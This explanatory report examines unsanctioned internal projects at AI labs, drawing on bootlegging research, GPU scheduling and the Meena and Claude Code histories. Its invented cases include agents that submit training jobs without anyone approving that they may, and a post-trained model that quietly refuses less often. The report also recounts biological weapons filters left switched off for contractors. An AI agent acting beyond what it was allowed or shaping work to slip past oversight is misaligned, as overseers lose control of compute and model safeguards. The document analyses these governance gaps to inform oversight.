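# Governing Unsanctioned Internal AI Projects Built on Company Compute

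## What counts as an unsanctioned internal AI project?

An unsanctioned internal AI project is work that someone at an AI company does with the company's chips or models without approval from anyone who has the authority to give it. The company is usually a lab such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta, which trains large AI models and gives its staff access to them. The project might be a script, a modified copy of a model, or a batch of experiments left running overnight. "Unsanctioned" refers only to the missing approval, so the motive can be good or bad. Some of these projects turn out to be useful to the company, and some leave behind a model or capability that no one has reviewed.

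There is very little research on hidden projects inside AI labs. Management scholars have written about hidden projects at drug, chemical, electronics and engineering firms since the 1960s, and most of the useful vocabulary comes from their work.

### Bootlegging and the terms around it

Hidden work of this kind is usually called bootlegging. Augsdörfer (2004), in *Path dependency in unplanned R&D*, credits the name to a 1967 publication by Knight and gives a typical case from Beecham, a British drug company. In 1982 a senior researcher, Dr Cook, read about a membrane filter designed for dairy products and fruit juice, and asked to try it on the fermentation broth from which Beecham extracted a drug compound. The manager refused, but Cook's team worked on the filter in secret for twelve months with help from the supplier. Beecham eventually invested tens of millions of pounds in a plant that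 used it.

*Going Underground*, a study of corporate research staff by Criscuolo and colleagues, adopts Augsdörfer's definition of bootlegging and divides it into three elements. The work has no formal authorisation and usually stays out of senior management's sight. Employees start it on their own initiative, and they intend it to benefit the company. The study adds that bootlegging may break a company's norms but not society's. That condition is easier to meet when the project is a membrane filter than when it is an AI model that answers questions its public version would refuse.

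Benefit to the company is also a less reliable criterion than it looks. In *The nature of underground innovation*, De Jong, Mulhuijzen and Schemmann (2025) interviewed and surveyed staff at a multinational car company and found three motives for hidden projects. Some employees wanted to change how the company worked, which is the classic bootlegger's aim. Others wanted to fix a problem in their own job, and others simply liked exploring. Projects that weren't meant to change the company tended not to spread, because their makers made no effort to share them. So a project can be harmless and useful to one person without the company ever learning of it.

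Permitted free time is different because the company has openly agreed to it. Under 3M's 15% rule and Google's 20% time, staff could spend part of their working hours on projects they chose. But the agreement covers only working hours. An AI researcher also needs chips, and permission to use the time does not settle which model the researcher may retrain. Skunkworks, which many writers confuse with bootlegging, have even more official standing. The name comes from a unit that the American aircraft maker Lockheed set up in 1943. The unit built the country's first jet fighter, working apart from the rest of the firm with management's approval.

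*Stealing Fire* (Mainemelis, 2010) uses "creative deviance" for the violation of a manager's order to stop working on a new idea. One of its examples is an engineer at Hewlett-Packard who defied David Packard's order to abandon a type of electrostatic display. The company later built the displays into more than half of its instruments. Creative deviance can be open, so it overlaps with bootlegging but isn't a subset of it. Many bootleggers have never been told to stop, because they never asked for permission. Dr Cook arguably fits both categories.

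Insider misuse is an employee's or contractor's use of legitimate access for a purpose that harms the company or others, or that the company's rules forbid. Security agencies do not exempt well-intentioned projects. *Defining Insider Threats*, guidance from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, covers unintentional harm as well as espionage and sabotage. It includes the negligent insider, who knows the security policy and ignores it. A well-meaning bootlegger who copies model files to an unprotected folder to save time fits that description. The practical difference between bootlegging and misuse is often whether the project merely lacked approval or broke a rule.

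Shadow AI is mostly a separate subject from unsanctioned internal AI projects. *Mitigating the risks of 'shadow AI'* (Hodge, 2025), written for the International Bar Association, defines it as generative AI tools that a company has not approved for internal use. Typically, an employee pastes company text into a public chatbot. Hodge cites a survey by the news site Cybernews in which 59% of employees admitted using unapproved AI tools, and three-quarters of those users said they had shared sensitive information. Executives and senior managers were the most likely to use them. In a 2024 poll by the German firm Software AG, nearly half of workers said they would keep using their personal AI tools even under a ban. Some people use shadow AI without knowing it because a software update added AI features to a program they already had.

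The main danger in shadow AI is that company data ends up in someone else's system. In an unsanctioned project at a lab, the company owns the powerful system and the employee already has access to it. Surveys on shadow AI therefore show that staff will work around an approval process, but they don't measure how many people at labs secretly train or modify models.

### How chips and models reach an employee

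Mainemelis argues that employees need permission for an idea only when they start to elaborate it, because that is when it starts to use materials, budget or working time that the organisation has in limited supply. In an AI lab, the scarce resource is company compute, meaning the accelerators (chips for training and running AI models, usually graphics processing units, or GPUs), storage and model access that the lab pays for.

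*Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik et al., 2024) describes how Meta's researchers use two clusters, or groups of linked servers that many teams share, with about 16,000 and 8,000 GPUs. A researcher writes a short script and submits it as a job, meaning one piece of work with an owner, a size and a duration. A scheduling program called Slurm queues the job and finds servers for it. Each group of users has a quota, a maximum number of GPUs based on its project's compute allocation. Slurm sets each waiting job's priority using the project's allocation, the job's age and other variables. Once a job has run for two hours, Slurm may interrupt it to make room for another, and no job may last longer than seven days. Longer experiments can run as a series of jobs, because a job can save checkpoints (copies of its state) from which a later job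 resumes.

Other companies' clusters probably work similarly. *Hybrid Learning and Optimization-Based Dynamic Scheduling for DL Workloads* (2025) describes Slurm as the de facto foundation for modern GPU clusters.

In this arrangement, a person decides early on how much compute to allocate to a project, and members of the group can then submit jobs within that quota. The priority score does not measure whether an experiment is a good idea, or even whether it is the one the project's sponsors had in mind. A manager could not easily review every job, because the larger Meta cluster received about 7,200 a day. Across both clusters, the average job used roughly 40 GPU-hours. A job that held one eight-GPU server for the full seven days would use 1,344 GPU-hours, or about 0.05% of the larger cluster's capacity for that week. These were general research clusters, and a lab may well guard its main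 training runs more closely.

At OpenAI, at least in 2024, leaders decided who got extra compute. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported for Fortune that the company reassessed its compute budgets every quarter. Researchers with a new project between budget meetings could ask leaders for "flex" compute, or GPUs beyond their budget. According to Kahn's sources, leaders routinely refused these requests from the Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems smarter than people.

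Compute was still scarce when OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in 2026. In Tae Kim's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, Brockman said that every team had people whose productivity depended directly on how much compute they had, and that "the most intense internal conversations we have are about that allocation." Mainemelis uses the term structural strain for when an organisation encourages more new ideas than it can fund, and he predicts more creative deviance where the strain is greater. A lab that hires ambitious researchers and then rations their GPUs looks like a good candidate for such strain, though this is an extrapolation, since the theory's own examples come from cars, electronics, lighting and film.

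Access to models matters as much as access to chips, and staff can use new models before the public can. Internal deployment means making an AI system available only inside the organisation that developed it, though legal definitions vary. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, notes that frontier companies use their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before any release. Anthropic had Mythos Preview available internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. Some models are not meant for release at all. In August 2026, Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* reported that Anthropic had an internal model that appeared stronger than Mythos and did not plan to release it.

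Internal versions can also have fewer restraints. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point out that labs often use helpful-only models for research. These models are trained to comply with any request, including those that public versions would refuse. Labs may also let internal systems read proprietary code, write experimental code, launch training runs and use other AI systems. Some employees can change a model's standing instructions. Labs have ordinary reasons for this. For example, a researcher studying how a model might help an attacker needs one that will discuss the subject.

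Access granted for one purpose can spread to others without anyone starting a project. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a case from Anthropic's own risk report. A setting intended only for internal use switched off the filters against biological weapons and the logging. From May 2025 to April 2026, it also applied to the platforms through which outside contractors gave feedback on models, which gave roughly 50,000 people unfiltered access. The case shows that a lab can lose track of who can do what with its models, but because the cause was the company's configuration error, it isn't evidence of how often employees misbehave.

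### Half-approved work

Approval is rarely all or nothing. In Augsdörfer's interviews at 57 English, French and German companies, nearly all bottom-up innovations started without management's explicit consent, but often with its tacit consent. An early bootleg project of some reading and a few small experiments looked much like a normal one. It became recognisably bootleg as the secret work progressed, and by then managers were less inclined to support it.

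Projects also differ in how many levels of management know about them. Criscuolo et al. observe that colleagues, and sometimes line managers, know about work that senior management does not. They quote a technologist who made a little of a new material, brought in close colleagues, built a prototype and tested it on consumers, all before telling the organisation. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Mining Underground Innovation* reports that research managers often see underground projects as harmless and do not object as long as people do their assigned work.

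In a lab, this means that asking whether anyone approved a project is too coarse a test. A team lead can usually let someone use part of the team's quota, but may have no authority over who retrains an internal model or where the new model goes afterwards. A project can also run under an approval given for something else. For example, a researcher with permission to test a model's coding ability might use the same job name and quota to train a variant of the model. The scheduler's records would all be in order, but the work would still be unsanctioned because nobody approved the training.

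Agents, which are AI models that carry out multi-step tasks with tools, make it harder to tell whether work is sanctioned. If an employee is approved to use an agent that then submits forty jobs overnight under the employee's name, it is unclear whether anyone approved the fortieth. Research on bootlegging offers little help here because it is based on the assumption that the person with the idea also does the work.

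### Three invented projects

Three made-up cases show how much the label covers.

**Project A** is a small script that sends code to an internal model and returns suggested fixes. An engineer wrote it to avoid switching between windows, and two teammates copied it. The team lead has seen it and likes it.

**Project B** is a derived model, meaning one made by modifying an existing model. A researcher wants an internal model to be better at long debugging tasks, so they give it further training (post-training), using a small fraction of the original compute. In every training example, a model does what it is told. The new model debugs well but also refuses less often than the original, a change the researcher has not checked for. The researcher did this work as part of an approved evaluation project.

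**Project C** is a group of agents that does AI research at night. The agents propose small changes to a training method, submit jobs to test them, read the results and choose what to try next. Their owner keeps each job under two hours so the scheduler will not interrupt it. The team lead knows that the owner "has some agents running" but has not asked for details.

| | Permission | Motive | What it touches |
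|---|---|---|---|
| Project A | Team lead agrees informally; nobody above knows | To make the engineer's own work easier | Company code and an internal model's ordinary output; very little compute |
| Project B | None for the training; the job borrows another project's approval | To give the company a better tool | The weights and the refusals of an internal model; leaves a new model in storage |
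| Project C | Team lead knows in outline; nobody has agreed that agents may start jobs | Partly curiosity, partly hope of a useful result | The team's quota, training code, and research findings that may feed into later models |

Project B is the clearest case of bootlegging, and its motive is arguably the most generous of the three. It is also the only one to leave behind a model with weaker safeguards. An official helpful-only model may refuse even fewer requests, but the lab knows that it exists. Project C resembles work that labs want to do officially. Kwon and Casper, for example, cite OpenAI's goal of having an automated AI research intern by September 2026. The owner of Project C might well have got approval by asking.

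A small change would move each project under another heading. Project A would become shadow AI if the engineer pointed its script at an outside company's chatbot without approval. Project C would become creative deviance if a manager told its owner to switch the agents off and they were running again the next night. Project B would become insider misuse once anyone, not just the researcher who trained the new model, used it to get harmful help that the original would have refused.

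## How common is hidden work, and does it pay off?

Nobody seems to have published a count of hidden projects at an AI company. The available figures come from Ford, a multinational that researchers gave the pseudonym Neptune, and the research departments of several dozen European companies. Estimates of how many people bootleg vary widely, mostly because the researchers counted different things. There is fair evidence that bootleggers do well, but much weaker evidence that their companies gain.

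### How many people have a hidden project?

De Jong and colleagues found the three motives for hidden work at the carmaker Ford, which also funded the research. According to a press release from MIT Sloan Management Review (2023), the team first interviewed 39 R&D employees at two German sites, 27 of whom had recently developed an underground innovation. It then surveyed 3,703 staff in two countries and received 929 replies, which described 420 underground projects and 479 formal ones. This comparison is unusual, since earlier research on bootlegging tended to look only at bootleg projects.

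MIT Sloan Management Review reported that 45% of survey respondents had developed a project without a manager's consent between 2018 and 2021. But three-quarters of the staff did not reply. If none of them had a hidden project, the share for the whole group would be about 11%. The true figure could also be above 45%, because people with hidden projects might avoid a survey that their employer is paying for.

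The definition is also loose. *Underground innovation*, an article from Utrecht University, where de Jong and Mulhuijzen work, describes the projects as ones that management had not formally commissioned. That would include much work that a supervisor knew about and would have allowed. The sample also included people in human resources, IT and warranty policy as well as engineers.

A small case at Ford prompted the research. A trainee built an app with a Bluetooth connection that cut a test procedure from five hours to five minutes. A supervisor found out only after noticing the trainee using a phone. The trainee had solved a personal problem and seen no reason to report the app.

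Augsdörfer arrived at a far lower figure from 123 interviews, usually with a company's head of R&D and one of its bootleggers. On average, 5 to 10% of researchers bootlegged, for about 5 to 10% of their working hours, so bootlegging took up at most 1% of a company's R&D labour. Even this may be too high, since Augsdörfer noticed that people liked to show off and exaggerated more often than they understated. At Neptune, by contrast, the senior specialists surveyed for *Going Underground* reported spending an average of about 14% of their working week on such work.

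| Study | Whom the researchers asked | What they counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| de Jong and colleagues | 929 R&D and support staff at Ford | People with any project lacking a manager's consent over four years | 45% of respondents |
| Augsdörfer | Heads of R&D and bootleggers at 57 companies | Researchers who bootleg, and the time they spend on it | 5–10% of researchers, for 5–10% of their hours |
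| *Going Underground* | Senior scientists and engineers at Neptune | Share of a typical week in 2007 spent on unofficial side projects | 14% on average |

The length of the period covered explains part of the gap between Ford and Augsdörfer's companies. Even so, if a random tenth of researchers bootlegged each year, only about a third would have done it at least once in four years. The rest probably comes from differences in definitions and in who answered, since a head of R&D has no way of knowing about a trainee's app. The Neptune figure is high partly because it covers only senior people with no project management duties, and because "unofficial" side projects need not be secret.

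For an AI lab, the Ford figure is probably the better guide to how many people have ever done something unapproved. Augsdörfer's figure is closer to the share who run a project they would want to keep from a research director. Both are rough guesses when applied to another industry, and neither shows how much compute such projects would use. People's limited spare hours don't cap that compute, because jobs on a cluster can run unattended.

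People who bootleg tend to do it repeatedly. For a doctoral thesis at Cranfield University, Masoudnia (2012) interviewed 55 bootleggers, found through personal contacts and engineering conferences rather than through their managers. They had pursued 189 bootleg projects over two years, an average of more than three each.

### Why people hide their work

Most of the reasons people gave for hiding their work are mundane. At Ford, some employees did not want to spend time getting permission, and some who were curious kept working without pay. MIT Sloan Management Review adds, from earlier research, that people want to wait until they can present their best case and that managers start demanding results once they know about a project.

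Masoudnia concluded that uncertainty, mainly technical, lay behind nearly all the reasons bootleggers gave. An employee has an idea that may not work, expects management to reject it if told too early, and works on it in secret to find out whether it works. In *Do formal management practices impact the emergence of bootlegging behavior?*, Globocnik and Salomo describe the same pattern of people gathering their own resources until enough is known for an informed decision.

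Management at Neptune rejected two technologists' product, saying that people had tried it years before and that consumers would hate it. The pair then made it by hand and gave it to ten people who lived nearby. Nine of them loved it, and the pair took the data back to management. A senior engineer explained that a senior manager has more power, but data "changes the whole power balance." Another developer at the company thought it was a mistake to ask management about anything new because "they all say no."

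The usual theoretical explanation is structural strain, Mainemelis's term for a company encouraging more ideas than it can fund. The concept goes back to the sociologist Robert Merton, who argued that people break rules when their society encourages them to want something but gives them too few legitimate ways to get it. Employees whose ideas the company turns down still have jobs that depend on innovating, so a few of them keep working on those ideas without permission. If the result is good, the company tends to reward it even if the work was unauthorized, which gives other employees a reason to do the same.

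Strain of this kind explains missionary projects, which is what de Jong and colleagues call projects meant to change the company's products or practices. A missionary holds an idea back until the time seems right and then tries to persuade others. Strain does not explain user projects like the trainee's app, whose makers rarely share them unless they hear a colleague complaining about the same problem. It also does not explain exploratory projects, whose makers enjoy the work itself, or want a reputation and the company of like-minded people. *Underground Innovation* (de Jong, Mulhuijzen and Schemmann, 2022), an earlier version of the research, used the word "lifestyle" for exploratory projects.

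The Ford team therefore widened the theory to cover other obstacles. A company may lack the resources to pursue its own innovation goals, which is the original form of strain. It may also make it too hard to get small improvements to daily work approved, or give people tasks that do not match their interests. At an AI lab, the equivalents would be a researcher whose team has no GPUs left for a promising experiment, an engineer who could build a tool in less time than it takes to ask for it, and a specialist in testing models who would rather train them. If the theory applies to AI labs, extra compute would help only the researcher.

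Some evidence from across companies supports the structural strain theory. *Organizational Antecedents to Bootlegging* (Globocnik, Peña Häufler and Salomo, 2022) studied 930 respondents in 124 firms. Staff were more inclined to bootleg where managers encouraged them to develop their own ideas, through personal support and systems for collecting suggestions. The theory predicts this, because encouragement produces more ideas than the official process can take. Practices that steered innovation in a particular direction had less of an effect, and there was less bootlegging where senior managers took part in innovation themselves. A lab that encourages its researchers to pursue bold ideas should therefore expect some of them to start unsanctioned projects.

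### What happened at Neptune

*Going Underground*, by Criscuolo, Salter and Ter Wal, is still the most careful attempt to find out whether bootlegging is worthwhile. It covers Neptune, a company that gave its researchers no free time for their own projects. They had to declare how many hours they spent on each project in their work plans, and managers audited the declarations. The study drew on interviews with 25 senior technical staff and 10 R&D managers, and on a 2010 survey of all 600 senior scientists and engineers on the company's technical career ladder. The survey received 408 replies, but many were incomplete, and the final analysis covers 238 people.

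The interviewees had been reluctant to talk about their own bootlegging because they feared punishment, so the researchers made the survey anonymous and used mild language. Respondents rated their agreement with statements such as "I am running several pet projects." They also estimated how much of a typical week they spent on unofficial side projects in the past year and three years earlier.

The study measured success by an annual rating. A committee of line managers compared each specialist with their peers on contributions to new products, processes and designs that created value for the company, then placed everyone in one of two bands. The higher band, which held 24% of the sample, brought better pay and promotion prospects.

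The researchers then fitted a logit model, which relates each characteristic of a person to the odds of a top rating. In simplified form:

log(p / (1 − p)) = 0.681 × b + other terms

Here p is the probability of a top rating, and b is the person's bootlegging time in 2007, measured in standard deviations from the average. One standard deviation was about nine percentage points, so b = 0 is 14% of working time and b = 1 is 23%. The other terms include seniority, motivation, support from managers, the record of the person's unit and the person's rating two years earlier. A coefficient of 0.681 means the odds of a top rating nearly double.

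Criscuolo and colleagues summarise this as a 17% higher probability of a top rating, without specifying whether they mean percentage points or a relative increase. The coefficient fits both readings, because its effect on a probability depends on the starting point. A note to the article explains that they calculated the figure for a particularly strong candidate, who already had a top rating and worked in a unit where a quarter of the staff had one. If this person's chance was about 42% at the average level of bootlegging, it would rise to about 59%, a gain of 17 percentage points and the largest this coefficient can produce. If the chance was 71%, it would rise to 83%, a relative increase of 17% but a gain of only 12 points. For someone who started at the sample's average of 24%, the model implies a rise to about 38%.

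The size of the effect also depends on how one measures bootlegging. With the agree-or-disagree statements instead of the 2007 hours, a one-standard-deviation increase is associated with only a 6% higher chance of a top rating. The two measures have a correlation of just 0.11, which is surprisingly low if both are supposed to capture a person's habit of bootlegging, even though they refer to different years. The statements also don't cover whether management knew about the work, so a trusted specialist with a lot of freedom could score high without hiding anything.

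Bootlegging helped only some people. In units with a strong innovation record, people who had bootlegged more in 2007 were more likely to have a top rating in 2010, while in weak units it made no difference. It also helped only where colleagues bootlegged a lot. The researchers' explanation is that successful units have spare resources and can relax the rules, and that fellow bootleggers lend each other materials and know how to get an idea back into the official system. They compared units very far above the average with units very far below it, and most people at Neptune worked somewhere in between.

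Partway through the study, Neptune began selecting and evaluating early research ideas more strictly, though staff had always had to register them as projects. One technologist complained that there was "no real space for seedlings" any more. The average time spent on bootlegging fell. People who increased their bootlegging time between 2007 and 2010 were less likely to have a top rating.

Criscuolo and colleagues suggest that these people had drifted from what the company wanted and found fewer colleagues willing to help. That may be right, but the effect was small. A one-standard-deviation increase was associated with about 8% lower odds, compared with a near doubling for bootlegging in 2007. Timing could explain the result just as well. A side project from 2007 had three years to become a product before the 2010 rating, while one started in 2010 had used up working hours and probably had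 nothing to show yet. The researchers acknowledge that they had no unaffected group for comparison, because the whole company tightened its rules at once. Experiments on monitoring are better suited to showing how control affects people.

### Does the company gain?

To check the main Neptune result, the researchers tested whether success comes first, since a specialist with a good record gets more freedom and can spend more of it on side projects. Bootlegging in 2007 predicted the 2010 rating, but ratings in 2008 and 2009 did not predict bootlegging in 2010. The researchers conclude that "bootlegging drives innovative performance, but not vice versa."

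That is stronger than the data allow. The 2007 hours are what people remembered in 2010, and someone whose side project had since succeeded might well remember having spent more time on it. The test also includes no ratings from before 2008, so it cannot rule out that a success in 2005 or 2006 had given a person the freedom to bootleg in 2007. Talent could also produce both the side projects and the ratings, although the model partly accounts for this by including an earlier rating. Finally, the researchers calculated their margins of error by grouping people into only three grades of seniority. With so few groups, the margins usually come out too narrow, which makes the results look more certain than they are.

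Even if bootlegging caused the higher ratings, that wouldn't show that Neptune benefited, because the company limited how many people at each level of seniority could be in the top band. If every specialist had raised their bootlegging from 14% to 23% of their time, the number of top ratings would have stayed the same. The committee considered real contributions, including sales and operating costs, so a bootlegger with a top rating had presumably done something valuable. But the rating can't show whether the official projects lost more than the side projects gained.

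Consistent with this, the study also found that people whose colleagues bootlegged more had lower odds of a top rating, other things being equal. The colleagues may have been competing for the same ratings, or work on official projects may have suffered. Weaker units may also have had more people looking for something else to do.

Researchers disagree about whether bootlegging takes time and resources from official work. Utrecht University reports that the projects at Ford did not detract from formal assignments. K. Venkatesh Prasad, a co-author who worked at Ford at the time, said that innovators used their own time. But Mulhuijzen found that most missionary and user projects took place in spare hours during the working day. One employee pretended to be extremely busy to make time for them. Others entered the company's innovation challenge with a wild idea, received a few hours a week to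 develop it, and spent those hours on something else. Masoudnia found that bootleggers mostly used company time and spare resources, and when those ran out they took what they needed from official projects. The managers Augsdörfer interviewed worried more about delays to official work than about money.

At an AI lab, a hidden project would often take GPU time from an official one. GPU time should be easier to measure than a chemist's time, and taking it is more likely to delay someone else's work, because a lab's GPUs are rarely idle for long.

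The best evidence about whole companies comes from a study of 124 firms by Globocnik and colleagues. Firms whose staff were more inclined to bootleg had newer innovation portfolios, meaning that more of what they were developing differed from their earlier work. The researchers conclude that companies are likely to benefit. But a newer portfolio is not necessarily more profitable, and novelty also brings risk in a lab, where an unexpected capability may be untested.

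A replication of the Neptune study that uses company records of who worked on what is hard to find. Later work has mostly extended the question to other settings. The Chinese-language review *越轨创新* ("deviant innovation") covers research from 2005 to mid-2022 and concludes that bootlegging has both benefits and harms. Unlike a meta-analysis, it does not pool the results into a single estimate.

None of these measures of success would reflect a risk that had not yet caused trouble. Neptune's committee gave credit for products and savings. If a lab used a similar rating, the researcher in Project B would get credit for a model that debugs well, and the missing refusals would not lower the score until someone noticed them.

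### Breakthroughs or small improvements?

Bootlegging owes much of its reputation to a few famous successes. After Toshiba's management rejected the idea of a portable computer, an executive named Tetsuya Mizoguchi worked on one in secret. The company launched it in 1985 and became the leader in laptops. Stories like this are a poor guide to how hidden projects usually turn out, because companies have little reason to publicise the ones that failed.

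Augsdörfer reviewed 41 earlier publications on bootlegging and found that they contradicted one another. Knight, who gave the practice its name, thought that most bootleg projects were radical. Others expected only occasional major innovations, or countless failures for every success. Very few of the publications made bootlegging their main subject, and most relied on a single case or a few lines of description. Only three took a negative view of bootlegging.

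His own interviews, which became the basis of the journal article *Bootlegging and path dependency* (2005), gave a much more modest picture. Of 48 statements that companies made about the technology in bootleg projects, 21 described mostly improvements to existing technology and only two described anything more radical. One engineering company broke its bootlegging down by purpose:

| Purpose | Share of bootlegging |
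|---|---|
| Small experiments to see whether an idea is worth proposing officially | 40% |
| Improving an existing product or process | 34% |
| Fixing an urgent problem for a colleague or another department | 20% |
| Developing new products or processes | 5% |
| Pure science | 1% |

These shares come from one company, and Augsdörfer warns that his tables have no real statistical value. But Masoudnia's later interviews support the general point. Bootlegging seldom led to radical innovation, even among people chosen because they did it often.

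Bootlegging to fix urgent problems deserves more attention than its share suggests. Human error often caused these problems, and people fixed them quietly so that nobody would get into trouble, expecting the same favour in return. As a result, the company did not learn that there had been a problem. An AI lab would want to know about these fixes even when they are harmless, particularly if the original mistake was in a safety test or a training run.

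Companies were pleased with most of the bootleg projects they described to Augsdörfer, and had developed 26 of them further or expected to. But the companies chose which projects to describe, and Augsdörfer points out that they had reasons to choose successful ones. When he asked about success rates in general, he recorded seven statements that bootleg projects succeed less often than normal ones and only two that they succeed more often. Masoudnia's figures are more informative because they include failures. Of the 189 projects that the 55 bootleggers had pursued, 147 were complete, and 81 innovations had come out of them. Some of those innovations later failed. Even an unsuccessful project could give the company useful knowledge, though bootleggers have good reason to mention this benefit.

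Augsdörfer attributed the modest results to path dependency. People get ideas from the work they already do, so their hidden projects stay close to what the company knows. They also lack the means to go much further. Developing a modern paint spray gun, for example, requires expertise in electronics, mechanics, fluid mechanics and pneumatics, which is more than one person usually has, but one person could improve an existing spray gun. Augsdörfer concluded that managers had no reason to fear losing control.

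This is hard to reconcile fully with the finding that firms with more bootlegging have newer portfolios. Perhaps small projects add up, or a few unusual ones change a firm's average. The studies also used different measures, and Augsdörfer looked at individual projects while Globocnik and colleagues looked at entire firms.

Augsdörfer's reassurance depends on conditions that may not hold in an AI lab. One person with a capable model and a few agents can draw on far more expertise than a lone engineer could in 2004, so the limits that kept bootleg projects small are weaker. And in a lab, staying close to what the company already knows means working on the models and the code that trains them. Augsdörfer noticed that researchers sometimes put a bootleg improvement straight into an existing project, so that the product changed without an official decision. A training method changed this way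 could affect every model the lab later trains with it, whereas a change to a paint spray gun only makes the spray gun slightly better.

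## What have side projects given AI companies?

At least two well-known AI products began as side projects: Google's chatbot Meena and Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for writing and running software. Meena's makers renamed it LaMDA, and it later helped Google build Bard, its answer to ChatGPT. Meena and Claude Code both went far beyond the small improvements that Augsdörfer found in older industries. But neither was pure bootlegging, because Meena grew out of free time that Google allowed its staff, and Claude Code came from a team that Anthropic had set up to try things out.

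### Meena and LaMDA

Daniel De Freitas, a Google engineer who worked on YouTube, started building a chatbot around 2018, according to Business Insider's *Two Google engineers built a ChatGPT-like AI chatbot years ago* (2023). Noam Shazeer, who had helped invent the type of model behind ChatGPT, joined later. Shazeer told an interviewer that De Freitas got few staff and began the chatbot as a 20% project, then recruited "an army of 20% helpers who were ignoring their day jobs."

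Shazeer may have exaggerated the part about day jobs, since he was telling a good story about a business partner. If it is true, the project had only partial permission, because Google had agreed to give up a fifth of each helper's week and their managers had presumably not agreed to give up more.

The fullest account of what happened next is Fox Business' *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal report. For years, people inside Google heard about Meena but the public did not. Some employees worried about chatbots of this kind because Microsoft had withdrawn one named Tay in 2016 after users goaded it into supporting Hitler. Gaurav Nemade was Meena's product manager until 2020, the year Google published a research paper about the chatbot. Senior managers therefore knew of the project within about two years, though the report does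 not say when they first heard.

The report gives no figure for the compute behind the early versions, but it puts Meena's training text at 40 billion words of social media conversations. LaMDA was much bigger. The abstract of Google's LaMDA paper, reproduced by Park (2023) in *Model*, describes models with up to 137 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), trained on 1.56 trillion words, 39 times as many as Meena. A group of volunteers could hardly have trained such a model on spare quota without anyone noticing.

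The Meena team asked to release the chatbot in a limited form, as OpenAI had done with GPT-2, but Google's leaders refused. The team kept working, and after the refusal Shazeer joined and the project got more data and computing power. The leaders had rejected a release but had not stopped the research, so continuing it was not creative deviance in Mainemelis's sense.

Nemade said the leaders refused because Meena did not meet the AI principles on safety and fairness that Google had adopted in 2018. A company spokesman said the chatbot had been through many reviews and Google had barred it from wider release for various reasons. Executives also turned down a public demo. They did let the Google Assistant team experiment with LaMDA. 9to5Google's *Google has looked at integrating LaMDA into Assistant since 2020* notes that Google later named Assistant among the products it hoped to improve with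 LaMDA.

In May 2021 Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, presented two prerecorded LaMDA conversations at the company's annual conference. Researchers had prepared them only days earlier, after a last-minute demonstration to Pichai. De Freitas and Shazeer left Google late that year to found Character.AI, although Pichai had personally asked them to stay. In May 2022 Google again considered releasing LaMDA. Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, said the company decided against it because of the controversy over his claim that LaMDA was sentient. According to *LaMDA Comes Alive?*, Lemoine formed that view during tests of LaMDA chatbots for hate speech and other toxic behaviour.

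The abstract of the LaMDA paper gives some support to the executives' refusal. Making the model larger improved the quality of its conversation but did less for its safety and factual accuracy, so an impressive demonstration was weak evidence that the chatbot was ready. Bard got a fact wrong in its first public demo, in February 2023. But by then ChatGPT had shown how much people wanted such a product, and Google had lost the two people who pushed hardest for one. Shazeer later returned in a deal that Gulf News puts at $2.7 billion. Current and former employees told the Journal that the executives had also feared for Google's reputation and its search advertising.

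Meena is a fairly persuasive case for delaying judgement on a project in its early stage. A manager asked to approve a chatbot in 2018, two years after Tay, would have had good reasons to say no. Letting the work continue gave Google a model that it could later build on. It is less clear how much of that Google owes to De Freitas. The company had been working on chatbots since the early 2010s, when it hired the inventor Ray Kurzweil, and OpenAI was developing similar models. Google would probably have built a large chatbot eventually, even without him.

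According to the Journal, reviewers decided who outside the team could use the chatbot, but they did not stop the team from training a far larger version. A derived model like the one in Project B might never have come up for such a review, because its maker never meant to release it.

### Claude Code

Field (2026) reported that Boris Cherny joined Anthropic in September 2024 and went to its Labs team, which had started that summer with two members. Bloomberg's *The Surprise Hit That Made Anthropic Into an AI Juggernaut* (2026) calls Claude Code a side project and says Cherny compares Labs to Bell Labs, AT&T's research arm.

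Claude Code was a side project only in a loose sense, because Anthropic had approved the search for a new product, even if nobody had approved this one. In Y Combinator's *Inside Claude Code With Its Creator Boris Cherny*, Cherny says that nobody asked for the tool, but that the team vaguely wanted a coding product and his job was to work out which one. Station F's *Boris Cherny, Anthropic* (2026) likewise describes his mission as prototyping what might come next.

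Cherny began with a small chat program, mainly to learn how to use Anthropic's API, the interface other software uses to call its models. The program ran in a terminal, a text window for typing commands, so he would not have to design anything more elaborate. He says in Platformer's *Claude Code's creator on the end of the software engineer* that the first version took a couple of days. Once he let the model use tools, he asked it what music he was listening to. It wrote a short script, in a programming language he did not know, to query his music player. Cherny posted this on Slack and got two reactions.

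Cherny built Claude Code without training a new model. In Latent Space's *Claude Code*, he says that he used the same public API as Anthropic's customers, and he told Platformer that the model at the time was Sonnet 3.5. An employee could have built much the same tool at home by paying for API access. Compute use grew with the number of users because staff could run the tool for free. By the 2025 Latent Space interview, a few people at Anthropic were using more than $1,000 worth of compute in a day.

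Cherny was also open about the tool. *Inside Claude Code with its creator Boris Cherny*, a transcript of the Y Combinator interview, says he gave it to his team about two days after the first prototype. *How Claude Code is built* (2025), by the newsletter writer Gergely Orosz, reports that an internal version was released in November 2024, and that 20% of engineers used it on the first day and 50% by the fifth. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked Cherny whether he was forcing engineers to use it. Amodei also took part in a launch review that November or December, so top management knew about the tool within roughly three months of its start.

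Anthropic debated whether to release Claude Code or keep it for its own staff, as Boris Cherny discussed on a podcast by The Pragmatic Engineer (2026). The company used the tool internally for four or five months before releasing it, partly to study its safety in real use, according to *Boris Cherny on Claude Code* (2026), notes on another of his interviews. Anthropic released a research preview in February 2025 and the full version in May. It says in *Introducing Labs* (2026) that Claude Code went from research preview to billion-dollar product in six months.

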